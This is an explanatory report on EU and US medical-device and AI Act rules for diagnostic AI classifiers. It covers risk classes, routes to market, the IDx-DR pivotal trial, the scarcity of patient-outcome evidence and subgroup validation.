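# AI diagnostic classifiers under EU and US medical-device rules: performance, uncertainty, human oversight and monitoring after sale

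## How diagnostic AI is regulated in the EU and the US

A diagnostic classifier is software that assigns a patient, an image or a sample to a diagnostic category. For example, one program reads a photograph of the retina and reports whether diabetic eye disease is present, and another labels a tissue slide cancerous or benign. In the European Union and the United States, such software is usually a medical device, and the company that sells it must follow medical-device law. The EU has also adopted the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a general law on artificial intelligence whose main duties for medical devices start in August 2028. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises and oversees diagnostic software under the same statute as other medical devices.

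### Thresholds and basic accuracy measures

Most classifiers compute a score, say between 0 and 1, and compare it with the manufacturer's chosen threshold. A score at or above the threshold counts as "disease". To find out how often the classifier is right, testers compare its results with a reference standard, a method whose result they treat as correct, such as a biopsy or the verdict of an expert panel. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the classifier does not flag. The table shows results for a hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, applied to 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease.

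| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A doctor holding a flagged result wants to know how likely this particular patient is to have the disease. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really are ill: here 90 out of 135, or 67%. It depends on how common the disease is:

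positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic moves the same classifier into a screening programme where only 20 people in 1,000 have the disease. It flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 healthy people. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but the positive predictive value falls to 18 out of 67, or 27%, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms.

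The threshold matters as much. If the manufacturer lowered it so that sensitivity in the first group rose to 95% and specificity dropped to 85%, the classifier would find five more diseased patients and wrongly flag 90 more healthy ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless follow-up test. That in turn depends on who uses the software, on which patients and for what purpose, which are also the starting point for device law.

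### When software becomes a medical device

Under Article 2 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745, or MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose in humans, such as diagnosis. The manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation define this intended purpose. US law is similar. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended for use in diagnosing disease, and the FDA can infer the intended use from the label, advertising and how the company distributes the product. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images.

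Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, not on its code alone. A neural network that measures lung volume for a research group is not a medical device, but the same network is one if a company offers it to hospitals for detecting emphysema. The intended purpose is also the basis for nearly all later decisions, including the risk class, the patients in the validation study, and what counts as misuse.

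### The EU: risk classes, notified bodies and the CE mark

Two EU regulations cover diagnostic classifiers. The MDR has applied since 26 May 2021 and covers classifiers that work on images, signals from the body or patient records. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/746, or IVDR) has applied since 26 May 2022 and covers those that work on samples taken from the body, such as blood or biopsied tissue.

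The MDR has four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that the rule does not place in a higher class is in class I, but a diagnostic classifier is very unlikely to qualify.

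A literal reading of Rule 11 would put a great deal of software in class III, because almost any missed diagnosis can lead to death. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, has tried to limit this effect in its guidance MDCG 2019-11. The group considers how critical the patient's condition is and how much the output influences the decision. For example, it places software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment in class III, and an app that analyses the heartbeat to guide a physician's diagnosis in class IIb. Manufacturers and their assessors rely heavily on this guidance, although it is not binding.

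The IVDR's risk classes run from A, the lowest, to D, which includes tests for infections in donated blood. Software for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer from samples is in class C. Tests that no other classification rule covers are in class B by default.

A manufacturer must hire a notified body, rather than certify its own device, if the device is in class IIa or above under the MDR, or class B or above under the IVDR. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU state has designated to assess devices. It audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines the technical documentation for every class III device. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, it examines the documentation for only a sample. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most five years. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark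 on the product and may sell it throughout the EU without approval from an EU agency.

Some classifiers on sale today have not been assessed by a notified body. Under the older EU directives, manufacturers could place much diagnostic software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The MDR's transitional rules let these products stay on the market until 31 December 2028 if the manufacturer met certain deadlines for applying to a notified body and makes no significant change to the design or intended purpose. For sample-based tests, the transition periods end between 2027 and 2029, starting with the riskiest class.

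### The US: three classes and three routes to market

US law regulates imaging software and sample-based tests, such as blood tests, under the same act and sorts them into the same three classes. Class I devices need only meet general controls, such as registration, correct labelling and, for most, a quality system. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device and which may require particular performance tests or warnings. Devices are in class III if general and special controls would not give enough assurance that they are safe and effective. Most diagnostic classifiers are in class II.

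A manufacturer can reach the market by one of three main routes.

- **510(k) clearance.** The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.
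- **De Novo classification.** This route is for a new type of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type in class I or II, with its controls, and later products can use the device as their predicate.
- **Premarket approval.** This is the route for class III. The manufacturer must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the device itself, normally with clinical studies.

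Diagnostic software has reached the US market through premarket approval, De Novo requests and 510(k) clearance. In 1998 the FDA gave premarket approval to ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and in 2020 it moved that type of software down to class II. In April 2018 it granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. That decision created a new device type, which allowed a competitor, EyeArt, to use the 510(k) route in 2020. The 510(k) route is convenient, but because each new product has to match an earlier one, the standard of evidence for a whole family of products depends heavily on what the FDA accepted from the first.

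The wording of a device's intended use can change its class. In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, software that looks for signs of a blocked brain artery on a scan and alerts a stroke specialist, and placed it in class II. ContaCT is intended to notify the specialist, who still makes the diagnosis from the full images. European guidance puts software that diagnoses stroke in class III. Much of this gap comes from differences between the two legal systems, but some of it comes from the difference between "alerts" and "diagnoses", and a manufacturer can change that wording on the label without changing the model.

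The US process also makes more information public. The FDA usually publishes a summary of the evidence behind an authorisation. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the notified body's file on a class IIa or IIb classifier is not normally public.

### How the AI Act applies on top of device law

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR and IVDR, and if that product must be assessed by a third party. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that most AI-enabled devices need a notified body and are therefore automatically high-risk, while certain self-certified class I devices may not be. Given Rule 11, practically every diagnostic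 classifier built by machine learning and sold under the MDR is high-risk.

For such a system, Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, governance of training and test data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Further articles set duties for the "provider", in practice the device manufacturer, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, here usually a hospital or clinic.

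Whether medical devices should also have to meet the AI Act's requirements was disputed at length in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept medical devices within the Act but gave manufacturers more time. Recital 40 gives 2 August 2028 as the start date of the high-risk rules for products under Annex I, a year later than in the original act. Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

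The operative articles make several changes that matter for a classifier.

A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit AI Act duties that device law already covers. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that fill in a regulation, and must adopt them by 2 August 2027. The acts must specify the AI systems concerned, the duties that may be limited and the conditions. The Commission may limit a duty only if device law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and the overall level of protection does not fall. The power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It does not cover post-market monitoring (Article 72), incident reporting (Article 73) or the deployer's duties (Article 26), so it cannot reduce a hospital's duties as a deployer. Until a delegated act is in place, a manufacturer has to plan for both sets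 of rules in full.

Under the rewritten Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer goes through the usual MDR or IVDR procedure, and the notified body checks the Act's requirements, including those on quality management, as part of it. The manufacturer does not need a separate certificate from a second assessor. Notified bodies already designated under the device rules may do this work if their national authority has checked certain competences and safeguards, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start.

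The European Union also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This could exclude a feature that sorts a radiologist's worklist by appointment time. The change does not affect a stand-alone classifier, which counts as a product in its own right.

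Article 111(2) gives products already on sale a grace period. According to recital 39, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the EU market. If that was before the cut-off, the manufacturer can keep selling the model without new obligations until its design changes significantly. This creates a rather awkward incentive for software that manufacturers expect to retrain, because leaving the software unchanged keeps it outside the high-risk rules.

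Article 4 of the AI Act already requires hospitals and manufacturers to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so they must take suitable measures but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The proposal to make device law the main framework

The compromise may not last until 2028. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023), which would amend both device regulations and the list of laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the proposal's aim as simplifying the device rules and reducing their burden (procedure 2025/0404(COD)). According to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*,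 the main changes include looser classification for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, pathways for breakthrough devices and predictable timelines at notified bodies.

The important change for AI is the Commission's proposal to move the MDR and IVDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply directly, to Section B. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as it now stands, only a handful of articles apply to Section B products, including the classification rule and provisions on real-world testing and on amending other laws. The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 would apply to manufacturers only once device law included equivalent ones. Taylor Wessing describes the result as device rules first, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

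Looser device classification could have a similar effect. A classifier moved down to class I would no longer need third-party assessment by a notified body, so it would not meet the second condition of Article 6(1).

Industry had already tried to get the same result through the 2026 amendment, and Parliament took its side in March. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary by a Portuguese innovation institute, describes an amendment that would have abolished Section A and made the MDR and IVDR assessment the main route for AI in devices. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, defended that position in April, arguing that Parliament had neither deleted nor weakened the high-risk requirements for devices and that only duplicate paperwork would go. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted parallel requirements, and by MedTech Europe's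 account its position decided the outcome in May. The Commission's own draft of the amendment had kept the AI Act directly applicable to devices, but its device proposal a month later sought to change that.

The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, is among those who want the AI Act to keep applying to medical devices. In its statement of 30 September, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned against a "sector exit" for medical devices alongside the device reform. Both sides have a financial interest, since the TÜV-Verband's members include notified bodies, which earn money from assessments, and MedTech Europe's members pay for them. In recital 37 of the July regulation, the legislators argued more neutrally that the AI Act deals with risks peculiar to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and complements device law without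 duplicating it.

The two sides disagree more about which law should impose the requirements on classifiers, and when, than about what those requirements should be. For comparison, the July regulation moved machinery into Section B, but recital 42 explains that, to avoid a legal gap, the Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. If the final device reform contains an equally firm obligation and date, the industry's claim that nothing of substance is lost becomes plausible. If it doesn't, device manufacturers could leave the AI Act's high-risk regime before anything replaces it, and the TÜV-Verband's worry would be justified.

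On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December, and Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the committee had settled its position. The same day, the TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had wasted a chance to improve patient safety, and warned of exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. This suggests that the committee's text keeps some form of exemption. The committee's vote does not change the law, and the July regulation stands until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text.

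### The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA regulates diagnostic AI under a statute and regulations that mostly predate machine learning, with no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and it explains in guidance documents how it interprets them for AI. In the most comprehensive of these, a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software, the agency recommends what a manufacturer should include in a marketing submission and how it should manage the device over its whole life. Predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make listed changes later without a new application, have a firmer legal basis because Congress added them to the statute in 2022.

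The FDA's draft guidance had not been finalized by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had listed its completion among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. These priorities are goals rather than deadlines, and one of the seven final documents planned for fiscal year 2027 was carried over from the year before.

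Even the final version will not be law. FDA guidance sets out the agency's current thinking, and a manufacturer may meet the statute's requirements in another way. Manufacturers still have good reason to follow the draft, because ignoring it risks questions from reviewers who helped write it, and answering them takes time.

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Text | Status | What it covers for a diagnostic classifier |
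|---|---|---|
| MDR and IVDR | Bind now, with transition periods for older products | Risk class, evidence, notified body, CE mark, duties after sale |
| US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and FDA device regulations | Bind now | Device class, route to market, controls, duties after sale |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binds now | Measures to support staff's AI literacy |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for devices | Bind from 2 August 2028 | Data, documentation, oversight, accuracy, deployers' duties |
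| Commission acts limiting overlapping AI Act duties | Due by 2 August 2027 | Possible relief for manufacturers |
| COM(2025) 1023 | Proposal, no legal force | Device law as the main framework for AI in devices |
| MDCG 2019-11 | Recommends only | How to apply Rule 11 to software |
| FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | Draft; recommends only, even once final | Content of submissions, management over the device's life |

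## What a manufacturer must show about accuracy before sale

Neither the EU nor the US sets a single minimum accuracy for all diagnostic classifiers. In the EU, Article 61(1) of the MDR and Article 56(1) of the IVDR already require the manufacturer to specify and justify how much clinical evidence its device needs, based on the device's characteristics and intended purpose. The AI Act's article on accuracy, which applies to device manufacturers from 2 August 2028, requires an "appropriate" level but gives no figure. In the US, the FDA compares most new classifiers with an earlier product and applies requirements written for that type of device.

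A single minimum accuracy figure for all devices would be hard to defend. A sensitivity of 87% may be good enough for an eye test that patients repeat every year but far too low for a test used to decide whether a stroke patient gets emergency treatment.

### Three kinds of evidence in the EU

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR)/Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (MDCG 2020-1, 2020) describes three kinds of evidence that a manufacturer should gather. Its recommendations are not binding, but they cover details that the two regulations do not specify.

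The first is a valid clinical association, which the IVDR calls scientific validity. The manufacturer must show that the software's output is linked to the medical condition. If software detects an irregular heartbeat from digital stethoscope recordings, for example, the manufacturer needs good grounds for linking abnormal heart sounds to irregular heartbeats. Published studies or professional guidelines are often enough. Where they are not, the manufacturer needs new data. The group gives the example of an app that measures sleep quality and predicts whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. Doctors already accept that poor sleep affects health, but not that sleep quality predicts success with the machine, so that claim needs its own study.

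Technical performance (analytical performance in the IVDR) means the software computes its intended output accurately and reliably from the input. The manufacturer can test this on reference databases or on data from earlier patients. For a phone app that reads the colour of a stool test for bowel inflammation, the manufacturer would test whether the app judges the colour as well as a person does, including in different surroundings.

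Both regulations use the term "clinical performance". To validate it, the manufacturer tests whether the intended users get clinically relevant results for the intended patients in the intended setting. Measures of clinical performance include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. The group recommends that manufacturers consider repeating this validation at every new software release and record the reason if they skip it.

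The law is stricter about the type of study for some devices than for others. Manufacturers of class III devices must include data from a clinical investigation (a study of the device in people) unless an exemption in Article 61 applies. For sample-based tests of any class, the IVDR requires a clinical performance study unless the manufacturer can justify using other data. The law sets no such default for imaging classifiers in class IIa or IIb, and a retrospective study on stored images may be enough if the images are good enough, numerous enough and come from the target population.

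The Medical Device Coordination Group says a prospective study, which enrols patients first and collects their results afterwards, may be necessary if the software's output affects decisions about patients. Read literally, that covers nearly every diagnostic classifier, but "may" leaves manufacturers a lot of discretion. One of the group's examples is software that finds aortic aneurysms on CT scans, supposedly as accurately as a radiologist. The group accepts as sufficient a usability assessment together with the clinical association and the technical tests, and mentions a retrospective analysis only as an option where data exist. It warns, however, that its examples are general indications.

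The manufacturer must also show that the benefits outweigh the risks in light of the "state of the art", which means what is currently accepted as good practice in medicine and technology, not necessarily the most advanced option. If radiologists working without software find 92% of a type of tumour, a stand-alone classifier that finds 85% would need some other advantage, such as working where there is no radiologist. Good practice can also improve over time, so a classifier that matched it in 2020 can fall behind without any change to its code.

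### Substantial equivalence and special controls in the US

On the 510(k) route, the predicate's accuracy becomes the practical benchmark for a new classifier. Manufacturers need varying amounts of new evidence to show that a classifier matches it. In June 2021 the FDA cleared a version of IDx-DR, the test for diabetic eye disease, on the basis of software and usability tests, without new clinical data (FDA, 2021). For a later version, the company ran the new and old software on images from the original trial (*IDx-DR v2.3*, posted by Innolitics, a consultancy that reposts FDA documents). This is a reasonable way to check a modest update, although any weakness in the original sample carries over to the evidence for the new version.

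FDA reviewers often expect a clinical performance assessment for detection and diagnosis software. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, warns that a submission without one may lead to delays or an immediate finding that the device is not equivalent. Simple measurement software may need only technical tests. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it covered had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate, while 68.6% had a retrospective analysis and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial.

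Special controls limit how far a manufacturer can rely on similarity, because a new product has to meet them as well as match its predicate. The controls for retinal diagnostic software are in 21 CFR 886.1100, which appears in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, the online edition of US federal regulations. Among other things, the manufacturer must:

- measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values for each condition the software reports, with a confidence interval for every figure;
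- test the software under the conditions in which customers will use it;
- measure how much results vary with the person taking the picture and with the camera;
- provide a training programme and test its effect on users;
- put a summary of the results and of the patients tested on the label.

The regulation contains no minimum for any of these measures. The FDA decides case by case whether the figures are good enough.

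In radiology, 21 CFR 892.2060, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, covers software that helps a clinician judge whether a lesion looks cancerous. The manufacturer must show that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population. It must also test the software alone and include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate accuracy in each. The rule sets no minimum improvement. The eCFR lists separate rules for software that only detects lesions or alerts a specialist, so the wording of the intended use affects both the device's class and the evidence the manufacturer needs.

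### Software alone, readers with software, and patient outcomes

The retinal and radiology rules require different kinds of study because this type of retinal test gives the result itself, while the radiology software advises the person who gives it.

In a standalone test, researchers run the software alone on a set of cases and compare its output with the reference standard. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, and it measures the software's sensitivity and specificity on those cases. It provides little evidence of how doctors will respond to the output. A radiologist may dismiss a correct warning or accept a false one, so accurate software may not improve the final diagnoses.

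A reader study measures that step. For example, ten radiologists might read the same 200 scans with and without the software, several weeks apart. If their average sensitivity rises from 80% to 86% and specificity stays the same, the software helped them in the experiment. The benefit in a busy clinic could be smaller or larger, because the radiologists know they are in an experiment, the set usually contains far more disease than their normal work, and no patient's treatment depends on their answers.

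A trial of patient outcomes compares people whose care includes the software with people whose care does not, preferably after random allocation, and counts events such as deaths, strokes or loss of sight. Only this design directly tests whether using the software improves patients' health, but it needs many participants and often years of follow-up, and the manufacturer may have replaced the software before the trial ends. A disappointing result can also be hard to interpret, because the cause may be a poor classifier, doctors who ignored it or a lack of effective treatment.

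Some trials measure a result between diagnostic accuracy and patient health. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the randomised ACCESS trial, in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. Completed screening is more useful to a patient than an accuracy figure, but it does not show that the patient's sight was preserved.

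### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR analyses two photographs of each retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). No clinician reads the images, so testing the software alone comes close to testing the whole product. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study on which the FDA largely based its authorisation.

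Between January and July 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy or symptoms such as blurred vision. Staff at the sites, who had never photographed eyes before, took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the central retina. At a reading centre in Wisconsin, three experts graded these photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output, and their grades became the reference standard. The manufacturer, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the trial ended.

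Partway through the study, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of retinopathy. They had planned this step in advance, along with a statistical correction to the specificity.

Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures and 819 entered the main analysis. The other 73 who completed the procedures were excluded, 40 because the reading centre had not completed their grading and 33 because the software rejected their images. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The main results come from a statistical model that also made the planned correction, and they differ slightly from these raw percentages.

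| | Value to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The first two columns are easy to confuse. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The higher figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, which reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements agreed beforehand. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls these higher figures "performance thresholds". Both results exceeded them, as Abràmoff and colleagues wrote. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above the threshold, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that IDx-DR finds more than three-quarters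 of cases, and weaker evidence that it finds more than 85%. To rule out a true sensitivity of 85%, the software would have needed to find roughly 90% of the 198 diseased participants.

In a worst-case analysis, the researchers assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, still narrowly above 75%. Of the 33 people whose images the software rejected, ten had the disease. According to the label, clinics should retest or refer such patients. Counting all 33 as referrals leaves sensitivity at about 88% and lowers the raw specificity from 89.5% to about 86%.

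The positive predictive value was 72.7%, but it should be lower in a typical clinic because the trial sought out high-risk patients. Of the 500 analysed participants who joined without that selection, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. At that prevalence, the sensitivity and specificity in the main results give a positive predictive value of about 69%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, it would be about 51%, so about half of referrals would be unnecessary.

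A small additional study covered the required check on users and cameras. Three operators using two cameras tested each of 24 people ten times. For 23 people, every usable set of images gave the same result, and for the other person, one result out of ten differed.

The choice of reference standard greatly affected the results. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, where experts graded the same pictures that the software analysed. In the trial, the experts had better pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, so they could see disease that did not show in the pictures IDx-DR analysed. The trial's lower sensitivity, 87%, is more informative for patients. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same severity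 scale. The software's result looks good compared with ordinary practice, although nobody tested the doctors and the software on the same patients.

The FDA considered the consequences of errors as well as accuracy when it weighed benefit and risk. In the summary reproduced by Innolitics, the agency noted that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a missed case. It also noted that a false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The same accuracy would carry much more risk for a disease that progresses within hours.

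Later products of the same type did not have to use the same targets. For AEYE-DS, a competing product, Innolitics lists criteria requiring the lower confidence limit to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. IDx-DR's lower limit for sensitivity was 81.8%, just below the first of these. The AEYE-DS manufacturer also ran prospective studies. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with more than 1,200 patients in total. The 510(k) route has therefore still involved new trials, at least for this family of devices.

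### How rarely trials measure patient outcomes

The IDx-DR trial ended once each participant had a result, and did not track whether participants saw an eye specialist, received treatment or kept their sight. If only half of the 173 correctly flagged patients had gone to their appointment, the benefit would have been far smaller, but the sensitivity would have been the same.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence of this further step in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. For all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, they collected the trial registrations linked in FDA summaries and searched for publications. They found registered prospective trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve devices had results posted in the trial registry, and twelve had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had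 trials whose main endpoint was a patient-centred outcome, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect endpoint, and a study like IDx-DR's would fall in this group.

The count of 34 prospective studies is probably too low. The search depended on links in FDA documents, some of which the researchers could not open in full, and it missed unregistered and unpublished work. However, their own breakdown lists four of the 34 trials as retrospective. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used the FDA's summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found that 53 of them, nearly 8%, had at least some prospective data. It found only six randomised trials and, again, only three devices with reported patient outcomes. The 2.5% figure therefore understates how common prospective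 accuracy studies are, but outcome studies are very rare by either count.

Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI devices with other devices or separate them by risk class. Their total includes non-diagnostic devices, for which a trial of death rates might make little sense. The study shows that public outcome evidence is scarce, but it cannot show that AI devices have less of it than other medical technology, or that the untested devices do not work.

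### Whether moderate-risk devices should have to prove better outcomes

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, and US law does not require a moderate-risk device to improve patients' health more than existing care does. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, distinguishes authorisation from clinical validation. European law treats diagnostics similarly. The Medical Device Coordination Group accepts that the benefit of software may be accurate information about the patient, because the final outcome depends on which further tests and treatments are available.

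This describes the law correctly, and a good practical argument supports it. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials after clearance, with at least 2,000 patients each. Running them for all 1,357 devices would take 2.7 million participants, many of them in trials of products that do nearly the same thing.

The argument is strongest where doctors already know that finding the disease earlier helps. Early treatment of diabetic retinopathy can prevent loss of sight, so an accurate test that reaches more people is very likely to do good. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that comparable evidence for early detection is lacking for glaucoma and macular degeneration. A classifier for either disease could be just as accurate and still lead mainly to more appointments and worry. It would make sense to concentrate outcome trials on new types of classifier whose extra diagnoses have uncertain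 value, and to let later products rely on the results if they perform equally well.

The argument also assumes that the accuracy evidence is sound, but the public record often lacks the information needed to check this. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing in people. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reported on a review of 903 devices, of which only 505 (55.9%) had a clinical performance study available at the time of clearance. The FDA may have seen more data than it published for some of the others, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot tell which ones.

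## Performance on patients and hospitals the model has not seen

If researchers measure a classifier's sensitivity as 87%, that figure applies to the patients they tested. A hospital that buys the classifier needs to know whether the figure will hold for its own patients and its own cameras or scanners. The hospital can judge this from whether the manufacturer's test data were independent of the training data, came from hospitals that did not supply training data, and represented the intended patients, and from whether the manufacturer reported results for subgroups. A device's testing can be strong on one of these points and weak on another.

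### Four properties of test data

Suppose a company builds a classifier for tuberculosis from 50,000 chest X-rays, all from one university hospital.

Test data are independent if the company did not use them to build the model. The company could set aside 10,000 of the X-rays, keep them from its developers and score the finished classifier on them. It would have to keep all of a patient's X-rays in the same set, because a model can do well on a second X-ray of someone in its training data without having learned much about tuberculosis. The developers also must not adjust the model after seeing the results, or the test data in effect become training data.

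Suppose the hospital X-rays most of its tuberculosis patients with a portable machine on the isolation ward, and everyone else with a fixed machine. The model may learn to tell the machines apart. It will still do well on the 10,000 independent X-rays, because they contain the same pattern. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) mentions a similar problem with skin photographs. If the pictures of melanoma include a ruler and the others do not, a model can learn to detect rulers.

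External validation tests the classifier on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. It would probably expose the fault with the portable machine, because other hospitals use their machines differently. But those hospitals might all be university hospitals that treat advanced tuberculosis, while the company sells the software for screening in prisons and homeless shelters, where many cases are early and faint. The classifier could pass external validation and still miss many of the cases its buyers want it to find.

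A test population is representative if it resembles the patients covered by the device's intended purpose in the ways that affect accuracy, such as age, severity of disease, other illnesses and the equipment used. This is separate from testing at outside hospitals. If a company supplied its software only to the hospital where it built the model, a random sample of that hospital's new patients would be representative.

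Even a representative test can hide poor performance in a subgroup, because good results in the rest of the population make up for it. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case:

lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ subgroup's share of patients

The formula assumes that every missed case falls in the subgroup. Strictly, the subgroup's share should be its share of patients with the disease. In 27 studies of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a product that reads chest X-rays, sensitivity averaged 84%, and women typically made up 47% of patients. On those figures, sensitivity could be as low as 66% for women if it were 100% for men. An overall figure reveals little about a small group. If a group makes up 14% of cases, overall sensitivity could be 86% even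 if every case in that group were missed. These are arithmetical limits, and there is no evidence that the Lunit product performs this badly for women.

Subgroups can also be defined by equipment. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, describes a program for finding lung nodules whose sensitivity was 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. False alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the scanner maker, so staff at some hospitals would have to dismiss about 50% more of them than staff at others.

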